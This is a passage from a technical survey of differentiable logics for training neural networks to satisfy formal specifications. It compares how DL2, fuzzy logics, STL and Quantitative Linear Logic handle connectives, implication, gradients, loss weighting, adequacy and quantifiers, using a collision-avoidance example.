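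Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, objected to the minimum because of what they call the shadowing problem. If five conditions all stand at −1 and a robot improves four of them, the minimum is still −1, and the robot gets no reward for its progress. They required that, when all parts have the same value, raising any one of them should raise the whole. They also kept several features of the minimum: the sign still shows whether the formula is true, and joining a value to itself leaves it unchanged. For positive values their "and" is a weighted average,

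> and(a₁, …, aₙ) = Σ aᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−ν(aᵢ − m)/m)

where m is the smallest value and ν is a positive constant. The smallest value always has weight 1 and larger values have less, so the average stays close to m. If m is negative, m · exp((aᵢ − m)/m) replaces aᵢ and the minus sign before ν disappears. To compute "or", one flips all the signs, applies "and" and flips the result back. Affeldt and colleagues proved with a proof assistant that this "and" approaches the ordinary minimum as ν grows.

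The price is that brackets matter. Combining a with b and then with c can give a different result from combining all three at once, and Varnai and Dimarogonas show that no rule meeting their requirements avoids this. (Quantitative Linear Logic, a recent alternative, keeps the brackets irrelevant and gives up the feature that a value joined to itself stays the same.)

In the running example, the margins are −0.5 and −1.5. With ν = 1, the "or" comes to −0.62, which gives a loss of 0.62. The gradient raises "left" strongly, as it should, but also lowers "right" slightly, because a turn that falls further behind loses weight in the average, which moves the average towards the better turn. With ν = 0.5, both scores rise. The shadowing requirement covers only parts with equal values, so it does not rule this behaviour out.

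The next table compares all the logics on the example. A negative gradient means that training raises the score.

| Logic | Loss | Gradient on "left" | Gradient on "right" | Gradient on "clear" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DL2 | 0.75 | −1.50 | −0.50 | +2.00 |
| Gödel | 0.141 | −0.32 | 0 | +0.24 |
| Product | 0.083 | −0.19 | −0.09 | +0.17 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.047 | −0.29 | −0.27 | +0.29 |
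| STL, ν = 1 | 0.62 | −1.51 | +0.09 | +1.42 |

The losses in the second column have different scales, so a lower loss doesn't mean a better logic. The balance between "left" and "right" is more informative. Yager's logic with p = 2 raises the two turns almost equally, so part of the training effort goes to a turn that is far from winning.

### "Not"

STL negates a formula by flipping the sign of its value, and fuzzy logics usually replace a truth value a with 1 − a. The fuzzy version works badly with comparisons. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 5 ≤ 3. The violation is the difference divided by the sum, or 2/8, so the comparison gets a truth value of 0.75. Its negation, "not (5 ≤ 3)", is true but gets only 0.25, so training would try to correct a formula that already holds.

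DL2 has no negation operator because it gives every true formula a loss of zero, whether the formula holds narrowly or by a wide margin. An operator applied to that zero would have no information about how far the formula is from becoming false, so the negated formula's loss would have no slope. DL2 instead rewrites the formula before translating it into a loss. It changes "not (x ≤ y)" to y < x and "not (A or B)" to "not A and not B", and continues until no "not" remains. This works for any formula built from comparisons, but it requires the formula itself, so DL2 can't negate a loss supplied by another program.

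The original DL2 needs negation because Fischer and colleagues find counterexamples by minimising the loss of the negated formula. Other training programs look for the input with the highest loss. For the running rule, the negated formula is "left < clear and right < clear". It is true at the 0.8 km encounter, so its loss is already zero and the search stops. A search that maximises the original loss would continue and might find a worse violation, with a loss well above 0.75.

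### "If … then"

Much background knowledge has the form "if A, then B", which classical logic treats as "not A, or B". This formula is true whenever A is false, so gradient descent can reduce the loss by pushing A towards false instead of pushing B towards true.

Flinkow and colleagues trained image classifiers with rules such as "if the network gives 'car' a probability of at least 10%, then 'truck' must be at least as probable as 'dog'". Suppose that for some picture the network gives car 30%, truck 5% and dog 15%. DL2 rewrites the rule as "car < 0.10 or dog ≤ truck" and multiplies the amounts by which the two inequalities fail, giving a loss of 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. Gradient descent on this loss raises "truck" and lowers "dog", each with strength 0.20, but it also lowers "car" with strength 0.10. If the picture does show a car, lowering "car" is harmful, and only the prediction loss opposes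 it.

With the 2023 fuzzy comparison, "car ≥ 0.10" is fully true and its slope is zero, so the rule gives "car" no gradient. The usual fuzzy implications then all give the truth value of the second comparison. They differ only when the "if" part is neither fully true nor fully false.

They disagree much more if a network's probabilities serve directly as truth values, as in the work of van Krieken and colleagues, whose example is "if it is a raven, then it is black". Suppose a network gives an object the probabilities a = 0.6 for "raven" and c = 0.5 for "black". The gradients below are those of the formula's truth value, so a positive gradient means that training raises the probability.

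| Implication | Truth of "if a then c" | Value | Gradient on "raven" | Gradient on "black" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kleene–Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 0.50 | 0 | +1 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + a · c | 0.70 | −0.50 | +0.60 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 0.90 | −1 | +1 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0.50 | 0 | +1 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 0.83 | −1.39 | +1.67 |
| Yager | c^a | 0.66 | −0.46 | +0.79 |

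The first two rows translate "not a, or c" with the Gödel and product "or". The Gödel and Goguen implications instead return the largest truth value t for which "a and t" is no truer than c. Łukasiewicz's implication can be defined either way. The name "Yager" is ambiguous, because Flinkow and colleagues use it for c^a, while van Krieken and colleagues use it for two implications derived from the Yager connectives.

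Van Krieken and colleagues argue against choosing an implication that never adjusts the "if" part, such as Gödel's. Most things that aren't black are not ravens either, so when a network reports a raven that isn't black, the mistake is most likely "raven". Suppose the network gives an object a score of 0.1 for "raven" and 0 for "black". The Gödel implication raises "black" with strength 1 and Goguen's raises it with strength 10, although the object is probably neither. Reichenbach's lowers "raven" with strength 1 and raises "black" with strength only 0.1. In experiments on handwritten digits, training with the Gödel implication produced a less accurate classifier than training with no formula.

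Reichenbach's implication can still go wrong. Starting from 0.6 and 0.5, gradient descent may end near raven 0.3 and black 1, so that the network first becomes sure of "black" because it saw a raven and then stops believing in the raven. There is also a problem of volume. Most objects are neither ravens nor black, the formula is already true of them, and yet each one still contributes a full-strength push to lower "raven". van Krieken and colleagues therefore pass the truth value I through an S-shaped curve,

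> I′ = ((1 + e^(s/2)) · σ(s · (I − ½)) − 1) / (e^(s/2) − 1), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

which leaves 0 and 1 where they are. With s = 9, the setting they used, the curve cuts gradients to about a tenth where the formula is almost true and more than doubles them around a truth of one half. Training then concentrates on the doubtful cases.

The choice of implication cannot settle which correction is right, because the formula doesn't contain that information. A logic that lowers "raven" assumes something about how common ravens are. In a safety rule, lowering the "if" part may be acceptable or may defeat the rule's purpose. If a driving system must brake whenever it detects a person, training could satisfy the rule by making the system detect fewer people. When the "if" part limits only the inputs, as in the 1 km rule, training cannot lower it, because training does not change the distance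 to the intruder.

### Where the gradient disappears

Gradient descent can correct a violation of a formula only if the formula's loss has a nonzero slope there. Fischer and colleagues give an example in which two numbers start at 0.2 and must both equal 1. The Łukasiewicz "and" computes max(0.2 + 0.2 − 1, 0) = 0, and the result stays at 0 if either number changes a little, so gradient descent doesn't move them. DL2 adds the numbers' distances from 1, 0.8 + 0.8, so gradient descent moves both towards 1.

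Zero gradients are common with Łukasiewicz's rules. van Krieken and colleagues calculated that if n truth values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, their Łukasiewicz "and" has a nonzero gradient in only one case out of n! (n factorial). That is half of all cases for two values and fewer than 1% for five. For Yager's "and" with p = 2, the share is 79% for two values, but it also shrinks as values are added. In one of their experiments with p = 1.5, the gradient was zero throughout the run, so the formula had no influence on the network.

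The product "and" rarely has a gradient of exactly zero, but its gradient is small when both parts are nearly false, which is when it should be large. The gradient with respect to a is b, so if both parts have a truth of 0.1, each gets a gradient of only 0.1. Taking the logarithm solves this by turning the product into a sum, log a + log b, whose gradient with respect to a is 1/a, or 10 in this case. The logarithm also prevents a long product of small numbers from being rounded to zero. However, it only works for the outermost "and", because its result no longer lies between 0 and 1 and other connectives cannot use it.

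DL2's "or" has the opposite weakness. If both shortfalls are 0.01, the loss is their product, 0.0001, and its gradient with respect to each shortfall is only 0.01. Progress therefore slows just before the formula becomes true, while a verifier would still reject the network.

Gradients don't shrink under Gödel's rules, but they can change direction abruptly. Van Krieken and colleagues tried "(a or b) and (not a or c)", starting from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. Gradient descent raises a until it passes 0.5, where "(not a or c)" becomes the less true half of the formula, and then lowers it again. So a hovers around 0.5 while b and c never change, although raising a and c together would make the formula true. From random starting points, gradient descent found a solution 88.8% of the time.

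### Balancing the two losses

The appropriate weight λ for the logical loss depends on the logic. Suppose that the correct advice in the running example is "left". The prediction loss then has gradients of −0.67 on "left", +0.12 on "right" and +0.55 on "clear". Both this loss and DL2 raise "left" and lower "clear", but the prediction loss lowers "right", because it is a wrong answer here, while DL2 raises it. The two effects on "right" cancel at λ = 0.12/0.50, or about 0.24, and "right" rises only if λ is larger than that. The product logic has smaller gradients, so the effects cancel at a larger λ, about 1.4.

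A comparison of logics at a single λ would therefore mostly compare their scales. Flinkow and colleagues searched over many values. For DL2, they settled on 0.4 with one set of photographs and 7 with traffic signs, and for the Goguen implication they went as high as 10. Earlier, Fischer and colleagues had used values between 0.01 and 0.2 for most of their DL2 experiments. Short trial runs did not reliably predict the best value for a full run, and the results did not vary smoothly with λ, so there was no obvious way to shorten the search.

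By 2026, Flinkow and colleagues had replaced the search with a formula that makes λ proportional to the length of the prediction loss's gradient divided by the length of the logical loss's gradient. They measure both gradients over all the network's weights. If we measure them over just the three scores in the example, the ratio is about 0.34 for DL2 and 3.3 for the product logic, so the formula removes most of the difference in scale. It doesn't help when the logical loss's gradient is zero, as with Łukasiewicz's "or" in the running example, because the network then learns nothing from the logical loss at any λ.

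Giving accuracy and the rule equal weight is also a choice, and not always the right one. An engineer may accept a large loss of accuracy for a rule that prevents collisions, but only a small one for a rule that makes a classifier more likely to mistake a car for a truck than for a dog. With several rules, each needs its own weight, and van Krieken and colleagues warn that different weights can produce very different loss functions.

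## Does a lower logical loss mean that the property is closer to holding?

Training lowers the logical loss, but an engineer wants the formula to be true. A differentiable logic is *adequate* if a proof links its loss to the truth of the formula. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) ask for this link in both directions, so a low loss should guarantee that the network satisfies the formula, and a network that satisfies the formula should have a low loss.

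### What DL2's theorem leaves open

DL2 has such a theorem, which states that its loss is 0 if and only if the formula is true. Some logics lack even this guarantee. Łukasiewicz logic, which Affeldt and colleagues list as inadequate, gave the unsafe advice at 0.8 km a loss of 0.

But DL2's theorem concerns only a loss of exactly 0. A rule that gave every true formula a loss of 0 and every false formula a loss of 1 would satisfy the same theorem, but nobody could train with it, because it has no slope. Capucci and colleagues object that in practice the loss is never exactly 0. This is a little too strong, since DL2's loss at a single input often reaches 0, as it did after two steps in the collision-avoidance example. However, training minimises an average over thousands of examples, each at the worst input that the search found, and this average rarely reaches 0. If the average falls from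 0.3 to 0.2, the theorem gives no reason to believe that the network is closer to satisfying the formula.

To judge whether the property is closer to holding, we need a measure of distance that does not come from the logic itself. One natural choice is the *tolerance*, the smallest t such that the formula holds when every comparison may fail by up to t. In the encounter at 0.8 km, the shortfalls are 0.5 and 1.5. Only one turn has to beat "clear", so the tolerance is 0.5.

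DL2's loss does not follow this measure. It multiplies the shortfalls, which gives 0.75 for this encounter. If "left" falls short by 0.1 and "right" by 9 in another encounter, the network is much closer to safe advice, with a tolerance of only 0.1, but DL2's loss is higher, at 0.9. The same happens with "and". Two comparisons that each fail by 0.5 have a DL2 loss of 1.0. If one fails by 0.9 and the other holds, the loss is lower, at 0.9, although the required tolerance is larger.

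The tolerance is easy to compute exactly, by taking the smallest shortfall for "or" and the largest for "and". But this brings back the shadowing problem, so it would be useful to have a smoother "and" that behaves like the exact one but trains every part.

### Three laws that cannot hold together

Let m(a, b) be the value that a logic gives to "a and b". Three properties would make it convenient:

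- *Idempotence*: m(a, a) = a. Without it, the loss depends on how many times someone wrote the same condition.
- *Associativity*: m(a, m(b, c)) = m(m(a, b), c). Without it, the loss depends on where the brackets are.
- *Shadow-lifting*: improving any one part improves the whole.

No "and" on the real numbers has all three. Flinkow and colleagues call this a no-go theorem and credit it to Varnai and Dimarogonas. The proof is short if we take shadow-lifting to mean that m is strictly increasing in each part. By associativity and then idempotence,

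> m(a, m(a, b)) = m(m(a, a), b) = m(a, b)

So m(a, m(a, b)) = m(a, b). Since m is strictly increasing in its second argument, it can't give the same result for two different second arguments, so m(a, b) = b. The same reasoning applied to m(m(a, b), b) gives m(a, b) = a. Any two numbers a and b would then have to be equal.

Varnai and Dimarogonas require less, namely a positive slope where all the parts have the same non-zero value. The impossibility still holds, but the proof needs some calculus. Fix a and write h(b) for m(a, b), so that the identity above becomes h(h(b)) = h(b). At b = a, idempotence gives h(a) = a, and the chain rule turns the identity into s · s = s, where s is the slope of h at that point. So s is either 0 or 1, and shadow-lifting rules out 0. Raising b slightly must therefore raise the whole by the same amount, and so must raising a. If both rise by 0.01, the whole should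 rise by 0.02, but idempotence allows only 0.01. (This last step assumes that m is differentiable where its parts are equal. A longer argument covers any continuous m.)

The 2020 paper contains only a remark with an example. If neither brackets nor repetitions mattered, the values 1, 1, 1.1 and the values 1, 1.1, 1.1 would both reduce to 1, 1.1 and get the same score, although the second is better.

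The "and" that Varnai and Dimarogonas chose is not associative, so the way a program groups conditions affects training. When n parts have equal values, its slope with respect to each is 1/n. Three such conditions joined in one step therefore get a third of the gradient each. If a program joins the second and third conditions first and then adds the first, the first gets half of the gradient and the other two get a quarter each.

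The loss can rise even when part of a formula improves. The "and" was also meant to stay between its smallest and largest part, scale with its inputs and have a sign that shows whether the formula is true. Together with idempotence, shadow-lifting and a mild smoothness condition, these requirements force the value of the "and" to fall at some point as one of its parts improves, which raises the loss. Suppose that one comparison always fails by 1, while the other starts by failing by 1 and then improves. With ν = 1, the loss of the conjunction starts at 1, falls to 0.83 when the second comparison just holds, and rises to 0.95 when it holds by a margin of 2, although the formula is equally far from true in all three cases. The slight push against "right" in the running example has the same cause.

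Shadow-lifting, which gives every part of a conjunction a gradient, can speed up learning, but it can also lead to the wrong solution. Varnai and Dimarogonas tested their shadow-lifting "and" on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two regions, with 25 runs per setting. With it, the robot satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than with the plain minimum. But when the robot got no guidance towards the regions, 60% of the runs ended in a feasible plan, against 84% with the minimum. The figure was 48% for an older rule based on averages, which also has the shadow-lifting property.

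### Which law each logic lacks

The table describes the "and" that each logic normally uses in training. The last column shows whether the value of a formula made of comparisons, "and" and "or" is enough on its own to tell if the formula is true at a given input.

| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting | Value shows truth exactly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel | yes | yes | no | yes |
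| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | no |
| Yager | no | yes | no | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| STL | yes | no | yes | yes |
| QLL, finite p | nearly | yes | yes | nearly |

Like Łukasiewicz's logic, Yager's fails in the last column because its "or" can reach 1 when neither input does. With p = 2, two false comparisons with truths of 0.8 and 0.7 give a fully true "or".

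The lack of idempotence is a bigger problem for some logics than for others. Suppose a condition fails by 0.5. If someone writes it ten times, DL2's loss grows from 0.5 to 5, while the loss under QLL with p = 5 grows to 0.96.

### What the Rocq formalisation established

Most of these entries have a stronger basis than a pencil-and-paper proof. Affeldt and colleagues wrote the four fuzzy logics, DL2 and STL in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if it can check every step. Where a logic has a law, they proved it there, and where it lacks idempotence they gave counterexamples. (They argued on paper that some logics are not shadow-lifting.)

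DL2 satisfies shadow-lifting because it adds the parts of a conjunction, and a sum has a slope of 1 in each part. For product logic, when all n parts have the same truth value x, the slope in each part is x^(n−1). This is always positive, but with ten parts at a truth of 0.5 it is only about 0.002. Shadow-lifting therefore guarantees the direction of the gradient, but not that it is large enough to be useful.

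STL took far more work. The 2020 proof covered the case where one part of a false conjunction rises slightly, and left the remaining cases to the reader. Affeldt and colleagues proved those cases. They first had to prove L'Hôpital's rule, a standard tool for limits of the form 0/0, because the Rocq library did not yet contain it.

The formalisation also exposed errors in earlier work by several of the same researchers. They had assumed, without proof, that their fuzzy rule for comparisons always gave a truth value between 0 and 1. A rule that divides the difference between two numbers by their sum gives "3 ≤ −2" a truth value of 1 − 5/1, or −4. The Rocq version replaces negative results with 0 and handles pairs of numbers that sum to zero separately.

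Other results concern how "and" relates to "if … then". In a well-behaved logic, "a and b" is no truer than c exactly when b is no truer than "if a then c". The four fuzzy logics satisfy this condition. DL2 satisfies it with a new implication that Affeldt and colleagues added because the original was only a way of rewriting formulas. STL fails it at every finite ν and satisfies it only in the limit, where its "and" becomes the plain minimum and is no longer shadow-lifting. Affeldt and colleagues also gave DL2 its first formal proof rules and proved that the rules never lead from true statements to a false one. On these criteria, they considered product logic and DL2 the most promising.

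All of this concerns the connectives as mathematical functions. A network with a DL2 loss of 0.2 may still be no closer to satisfying its specification than one with a loss of 0.3, as the two encounters above show.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

QLL satisfies associativity and shadow-lifting but is only approximately idempotent. Flinkow and colleagues justify its design by what they call naturality. Because the logical loss is added to a prediction loss, they argue, the logic should use operations that already make sense for losses.

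QLL's values lie on the extended real line, the real numbers plus −∞ and +∞. Lower values are truer, so −∞ is as true as possible and +∞ as false as possible. The comparison x ≤ y has the loss x − y. DL2 would replace a negative result with 0, but QLL keeps it, so a comparison that holds by 0.2 has a loss of −0.2. Negation changes the sign of the loss.

The basic "and" in QLL is the sum, a + b. Logits and cross-entropies from independent sources add up, and QLL treats independent conditions the same way. The sum is called the linear "and" because the idea comes from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic treats assumptions as resources, so using one twice is different from using it once, just as buying two tickets costs more than buying one.

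Specifications mostly use a different "and", which places two conditions on the same output. In linear logic with real-valued losses, this "and" is the maximum of the two losses, and the matching "or" is the minimum. They measure the tolerance exactly, but they train only one part at a time. QLL replaces them with smooth versions:

> soft "or" of a and b = −(1/p) · log(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))
>
> soft "and" of a and b = (1/p) · log(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

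Here log is the natural logarithm and p is a positive number called the *hardness*. (The words are safer than symbols, because the formulas in the two QLL papers use ∩ and ∪ the opposite way round.)

If c is the soft "and" of a and b, then e^(pc) = e^(pa) + e^(pb). Brackets don't matter because soft "and" is ordinary addition on this exponential scale, and addition is associative. Idempotence fails because adding e^(pa) to itself doubles it, so the soft "and" of a with itself is a + (log 2)/p. The soft "or" of a with itself is a − (log 2)/p.

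For soft "or", the slope with respect to a is e^(pb) / (e^(pa) + e^(pb)), so the part with the smaller loss has the larger slope. For soft "and", it is e^(pa) / (e^(pa) + e^(pb)), so the part with the larger loss has the larger slope. In both cases the two slopes are positive and add up to 1. The next table applies these formulas to the running example, with shortfalls of 0.5 for "left" and 1.5 for "right".

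| Hardness p | Soft "or" | Share for "left" | Share for "right" | Soft "and" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.187 | 73% | 27% | 1.813 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 88% | 12% | 1.563 |
| 5 | 0.499 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.501 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 1.5 |

As p grows, soft "or" approaches the minimum and soft "and" the maximum.

Because the slopes always add up to 1, the gradient doesn't fade just before the formula becomes true, as it does with DL2's "or". It also remains nonzero after the formula becomes true, which helps the search for counterexamples. Where the formula holds, DL2's loss is 0, usually at all nearby inputs too, so PGD has no slope to follow. QLL's loss is lower where the formula holds by a wide margin than where it barely holds, so PGD can climb towards inputs where it barely holds. STL has this advantage too. Flinkow and colleagues suggest it as one reason why networks trained with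 QLL mostly passed verification more often than the others in their experiments.

### How the hardness changes the verdict

Flinkow and colleagues prove that with p = ∞, a QLL loss is 0 or less exactly when the formula is true. Training uses a finite p, for which this equivalence no longer holds. Suppose that both turns fall short of "clear" by 0.3. The rule is false, but at p = 1 soft "or" gives 0.3 − 0.69 = −0.39, which wrongly indicates that the rule is satisfied. At p = 5 it gives 0.3 − 0.14 = 0.16, which correctly indicates a violation. In this example, the sign is correct once p exceeds about 2.3.

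The error can even reverse the order of two inputs. In the second column below, "left" scores 0.1 higher than "clear" and "right" scores 5 lower, so the rule holds.

| Hardness p | Both turns fall short by 0.3 (unsafe) | "Left" wins by 0.1, "right" loses by 5 (safe) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.39 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| ∞ | 0.30 | −0.10 |

At p = 1 the unsafe encounter has the lower loss. A search for the highest loss would therefore select the safe encounter, and training would then adjust the network on an input where nothing was wrong.

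Soft "and" overestimates the loss, so a true formula can look slightly false. If two comparisons both hold by 0.1, for example, the loss at p = 5 is −0.1 + 0.14 = 0.04. Local robustness requires the right class to score higher than every other class. Its formula contains only "and", so a QLL loss of 0 or less at an input guarantees that the formula is true there. The same loss doesn't guarantee that the collision-avoidance rule is true, because that rule contains an "or".

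The error of a connective with n parts is at most (log n)/p. In a longer formula, the errors at worst add up. A formula with k two-part connectives is therefore true at any input where its loss is below −k · (log 2)/p, and false where its loss is above k · (log 2)/p. Between those limits, the sign of the loss doesn't determine whether the formula is true. For a classifier with ten classes, the robustness formula joins nine comparisons, so at p = 5 the largest possible error is (log 9)/5, or about 0.44.

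A larger p narrows this band but brings back shadowing. At p = 50, "right" in the running example receives about 2 × 10⁻²² of the gradient. This share is positive, as the theorem on shadow-lifting requires, but too small to affect training.

The effect of p also depends on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by five has the same effect on the gradient shares as multiplying p by five. A network with large logits therefore trains under a harder logic than one with small logits, even if both use p = 5. Capucci and colleagues make the underlying algebraic point that all finite values of p give the same structure up to a change of scale, and only p = ∞ gives a different one.

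If an "and" is continuous, has values on both sides of a threshold, and falls on the correct side in every case, it cannot be strictly increasing. When one part is exactly at the threshold and the other is comfortably true, making the first part slightly worse makes the whole false. Because the "and" is continuous, the whole must then be exactly at the threshold too, and it stays there however much the second part improves. Varnai and Dimarogonas use this step in a related proof. STL's "and" has this flat stretch, while QLL's has an error near the threshold. DL2 has neither problem only because it has no values beyond "true", so it lacks the slope that PGD could use there.

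### Reading the loss as a degree of proof

In response to this mismatch, Capucci and colleagues argue that the logic should measure satisfaction in degrees, because a yes-or-no notion can never match a loss that varies continuously. For example, if a robustness rule allows an output to move by 0.05, a network whose output moves by 0.0499 passes and one whose output moves by 0.0501 fails, although they behave almost identically. Capucci and colleagues define the degree to which a network satisfies a formula at an input as e^(−loss). A loss of 0 gives a degree of 1, positive losses give degrees between 0 and 1, and negative losses give degrees above 1.

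This definition alone would only rename the loss, but QLL also has a set of proof rules that produces the same number in another way. In ordinary logic a proof is either correct or incorrect, but in QLL every proof has a *validity*, a number from 0 to ∞. A proof starts from the network's scores at one input, and each rule specifies how to combine the validities of the previous steps. The *provability* of a formula is the highest validity among its proofs.

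In the running example, the scores give "left ≥ clear" a validity of e^(−0.5), or 0.61, and "right ≥ clear" a validity of e^(−1.5), or 0.22. At p = 1, the rule for "or" adds the validities of its two branches, so the whole formula has a provability of 0.83, or e^(−0.187), which matches the soft "or" in the table above. The same addition explains the false verdict when both turns fall short by 0.3. Each branch then has a validity of 0.74, and their sum is 1.48. Because this exceeds 1, the formula counts as proved although neither branch holds.

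The quantitative adequacy theorem states that the two numbers always agree. For every formula φ without quantifiers, every hardness p and every input x,

> e^(−loss of φ at x) = provability of φ from the network's scores at x

So every value of the loss has a logical meaning, whereas DL2's theorem gives a meaning only to a loss of 0. A lower loss at x always means a higher provability at x.

Several other results make the proof rules credible as a logic. Mathematicians often prove a lemma and then use it in a longer proof. Capucci and colleagues show that one can always remove such detours from a QLL proof without reducing its validity. This leaves only finitely many proofs to compare, so a program can compute the provability of any formula. The result also implies that the constant "false" has a provability of 0. As p grows, provability approaches its value at p = ∞, where a statement's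 provability is at least 1 exactly when the statement is provable in ordinary linear logic. Capucci and colleagues report that Bailitis and colleagues have since formalised the removal of detours in Rocq.

The adequacy theorem needs one proof rule that the basic calculus lacks. Capucci and colleagues call the logical status of this rule their most pressing puzzle.

More importantly, the theorem connects the loss to provability in QLL, whereas a verifier checks ordinary truth. Capucci and colleagues offer a yes-or-no reading in which a formula counts as satisfied whenever its provability is above 0. This test is far too weak for formulas about a network's scores. The scores are finite, so the loss is finite and the provability, e^(−loss), is always positive. The unsafe advice at 0.8 km would count as satisfying the rule, with a provability of 0.83. The useful threshold is 1, where QLL agrees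 with ordinary truth exactly only at p = ∞. For finite p, it agrees up to the error of (log 2)/p per connective.

### From one input to the whole region

The theorem also holds for one input at a time. A specification begins with "for every input", but QLL's formal theory does not yet include this quantifier over continuously many inputs, though an extension is under way. For now, PGD's search for the worst input replaces the quantifier.

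Suppose that a trained network has a QLL loss of −1 at the worst input PGD can find, with p = 5 and a single "or" in the formula. The error of the soft "or" is at most 0.14, much less than 1, so the formula is certainly true at that input. It may still be false at an input that PGD missed, and a better logic would not change this. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound linking the loss on test data to the truth of the specification, and note that one would be very valuable because verification takes so much more computation than training. Such a bound would have to limit how far the loss can rise between the inputs the search has tried, and calculating such limits is the computationally demanding part of a verifier's work.

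## Can differentiable logics express "for all inputs" and "there exists"?

A logic can be "expressive enough" in three senses:

- A formula is *writable* if the logic's syntax can state it.
- Its loss is adequate if the value tracks whether the formula is true.
- It is *trainable* if lowering the loss in practice produces networks that satisfy the formula.

A logic can have one of these properties without another. For example, Łukasiewicz logic can express the collision-avoidance rule but is not adequate, while a loss that is 0 for true and 1 for false is adequate but not trainable.

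"For all inputs" is a hard case in all three senses. Nearly every specification begins with it, and most differentiable logics cannot state it.

### Handling the quantifier outside the logic

In *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) list the choice of connectives as one of the main decisions in designing a differentiable logic. Their example language has comparisons, "and" and "not", but no quantifiers. In a later paper, Ślusarz and colleagues note that DL2 does not include "for all" in its language and that the STL connectives cover only formulas without quantifiers. QLL's adequacy theorem has the same limit, since it holds for one input at a time.

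In practice, the logic translates only the postcondition, and PGD's search replaces "for every input that satisfies the precondition". Training therefore reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

PGD's projection step also restricts the shape of the region. Projecting onto a box is easy because the program can clip each input to its range separately. Most other shapes need more computation, so preconditions usually have to be boxes.

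In the framework that Flinkow and colleagues published in 2025, the precondition also can't mention the network's output, so a rule can't start with "if the network is confident at x, then …". An engineer can move the condition into the postcondition, as "the network is not confident at x, or …", but training can then satisfy the rule by making the network less confident.

### Turning a precondition into boxes

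The 2025 framework defines the region for a precondition step by step:

- A condition l ≤ xᵢ ≤ u gives a box in which input i runs from l to u and all other inputs cover their full ranges.
- "A and B" gives the intersection of the two regions.
- "A or B" gives their union.
- "Not A" gives everything outside the region for A.

Suppose a rule applies when the distance is at most 1 km and the intruder flies at 100 m/s or more. The intersection of two boxes is a box, so PGD can use it directly. If we change "and" to "or", the region becomes L-shaped. The definition still covers this region, but the published code cannot represent it because it stores only one lower and one upper bound for each input.

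The engineer can avoid this without approximation by splitting the rule in two, because "if A or B, then Q" means the same as "if A then Q, and if B then Q". Each of the two rules then needs only one box. The number of boxes can grow quickly, though. With five inputs, the region outside a single box takes up to ten boxes to cover. Using the smallest box around the L instead would be a mistake, because that box is the entire input space, and the network would have to satisfy the rule for slow, distant intruders too.

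Even a simple precondition is easy to get wrong by hand. ACAS Xu's Property 2 concerns intruders that fly at 60 ft/s or less, but Flinkow and colleagues list 60 ft/s as the *lower* bound and leave the upper bound at its maximum, so their box describes intruders that fly at 60 ft/s or more. The error affected no results because they ran no experiments on ACAS Xu.

Some preconditions don't reduce to boxes. One example is "the speed of aircraft A is at most the speed of aircraft B", with both speeds between 0 and 300 m/s. If we plot one speed against the other, the allowed region is a triangle that fills half of a square. The smallest box around the triangle is the whole square, so half of that box violates the precondition. The largest box inside the triangle covers only half of the triangle.

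Flinkow and colleagues met this problem with their gliding drone. The original limits on the drone's height depended on its horizontal position, because it should follow a sloping line. A box needs constant limits, so it cannot represent these. They mention that a convex hull would fit the input region more closely, but constructing one would take a lot of computation.

PGD can easily handle a single inequality like A ≤ B on its own. If A exceeds B, it moves to the nearest allowed point by replacing both speeds with their average. This can fail when there are other limits. Suppose A must lie between 100 and 200 and B between 0 and 150, and the search has reached A = 100, B = 20. Averaging gives 60 and 60, and clipping A back to its limits gives A = 100, B = 60, which breaks A ≤ B again. The nearest allowed point is A = 100, B = 100, and finding such points in general means solving a small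 optimisation problem at every step.

Sometimes a substitution helps. If both speeds run from 0 to 300, we can write A = t · B, with t between 0 and 1, and let PGD search over the box of values for t and B. But somebody has to find a suitable substitution for each rule.

### "For all" as a long "and"

If a variable has finitely many values, "for all" is an "and" with one part for each value. For example, "the right digit scores at least as high as every other digit" is nine comparisons joined by "and". Any differentiable logic can translate it. Ślusarz and colleagues treat all finite quantifiers this way.

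For a continuous variable, replacing "for all" with a conjunction of the conditions at, say, 1,000 sampled encounters is unsound, because the formula can hold at all 1,000 and fail at another. The conjunction's value also depends on the sample size. In product logic, 1,000 encounters with a truth value of 0.99 each have a joint truth value of about 0.00004. In DL2, doubling the sample roughly doubles the loss.

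Logic Tensor Networks, an earlier framework for training with logic, also work with finite lists. Ślusarz and colleagues describe each variable as standing for a finite sequence of real-valued data. An aggregator, such as a minimum or some kind of mean, can then combine the truth values along the list into one number. Ślusarz and colleagues object that a finite list leaves out the unknown probability distribution behind the data, which a loss should approximate. For verification, the list has the same fault as the 1,000 sampled encounters.

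### The Logic of Differentiable Logics

Ślusarz and colleagues built the Logic of Differentiable Logics (LDL), a common language for DL2, the fuzzy logics and the STL connectives. LDL's syntax includes quantifiers, which can be nested in any order. An engineer writes the formula once and then chooses which logic interprets "and", "or" and the comparisons.

In LDL, each continuous variable has a probability distribution. Truer formulas have higher values, so the value of "for all x" should come from the input where the rest of the formula has its lowest value. LDL defines it by integrating the value of the rest of the formula times the probability density over a small ball around that input, then letting the ball shrink to a point. For "there exists", the ball surrounds the input where the rest of the formula has its highest value.

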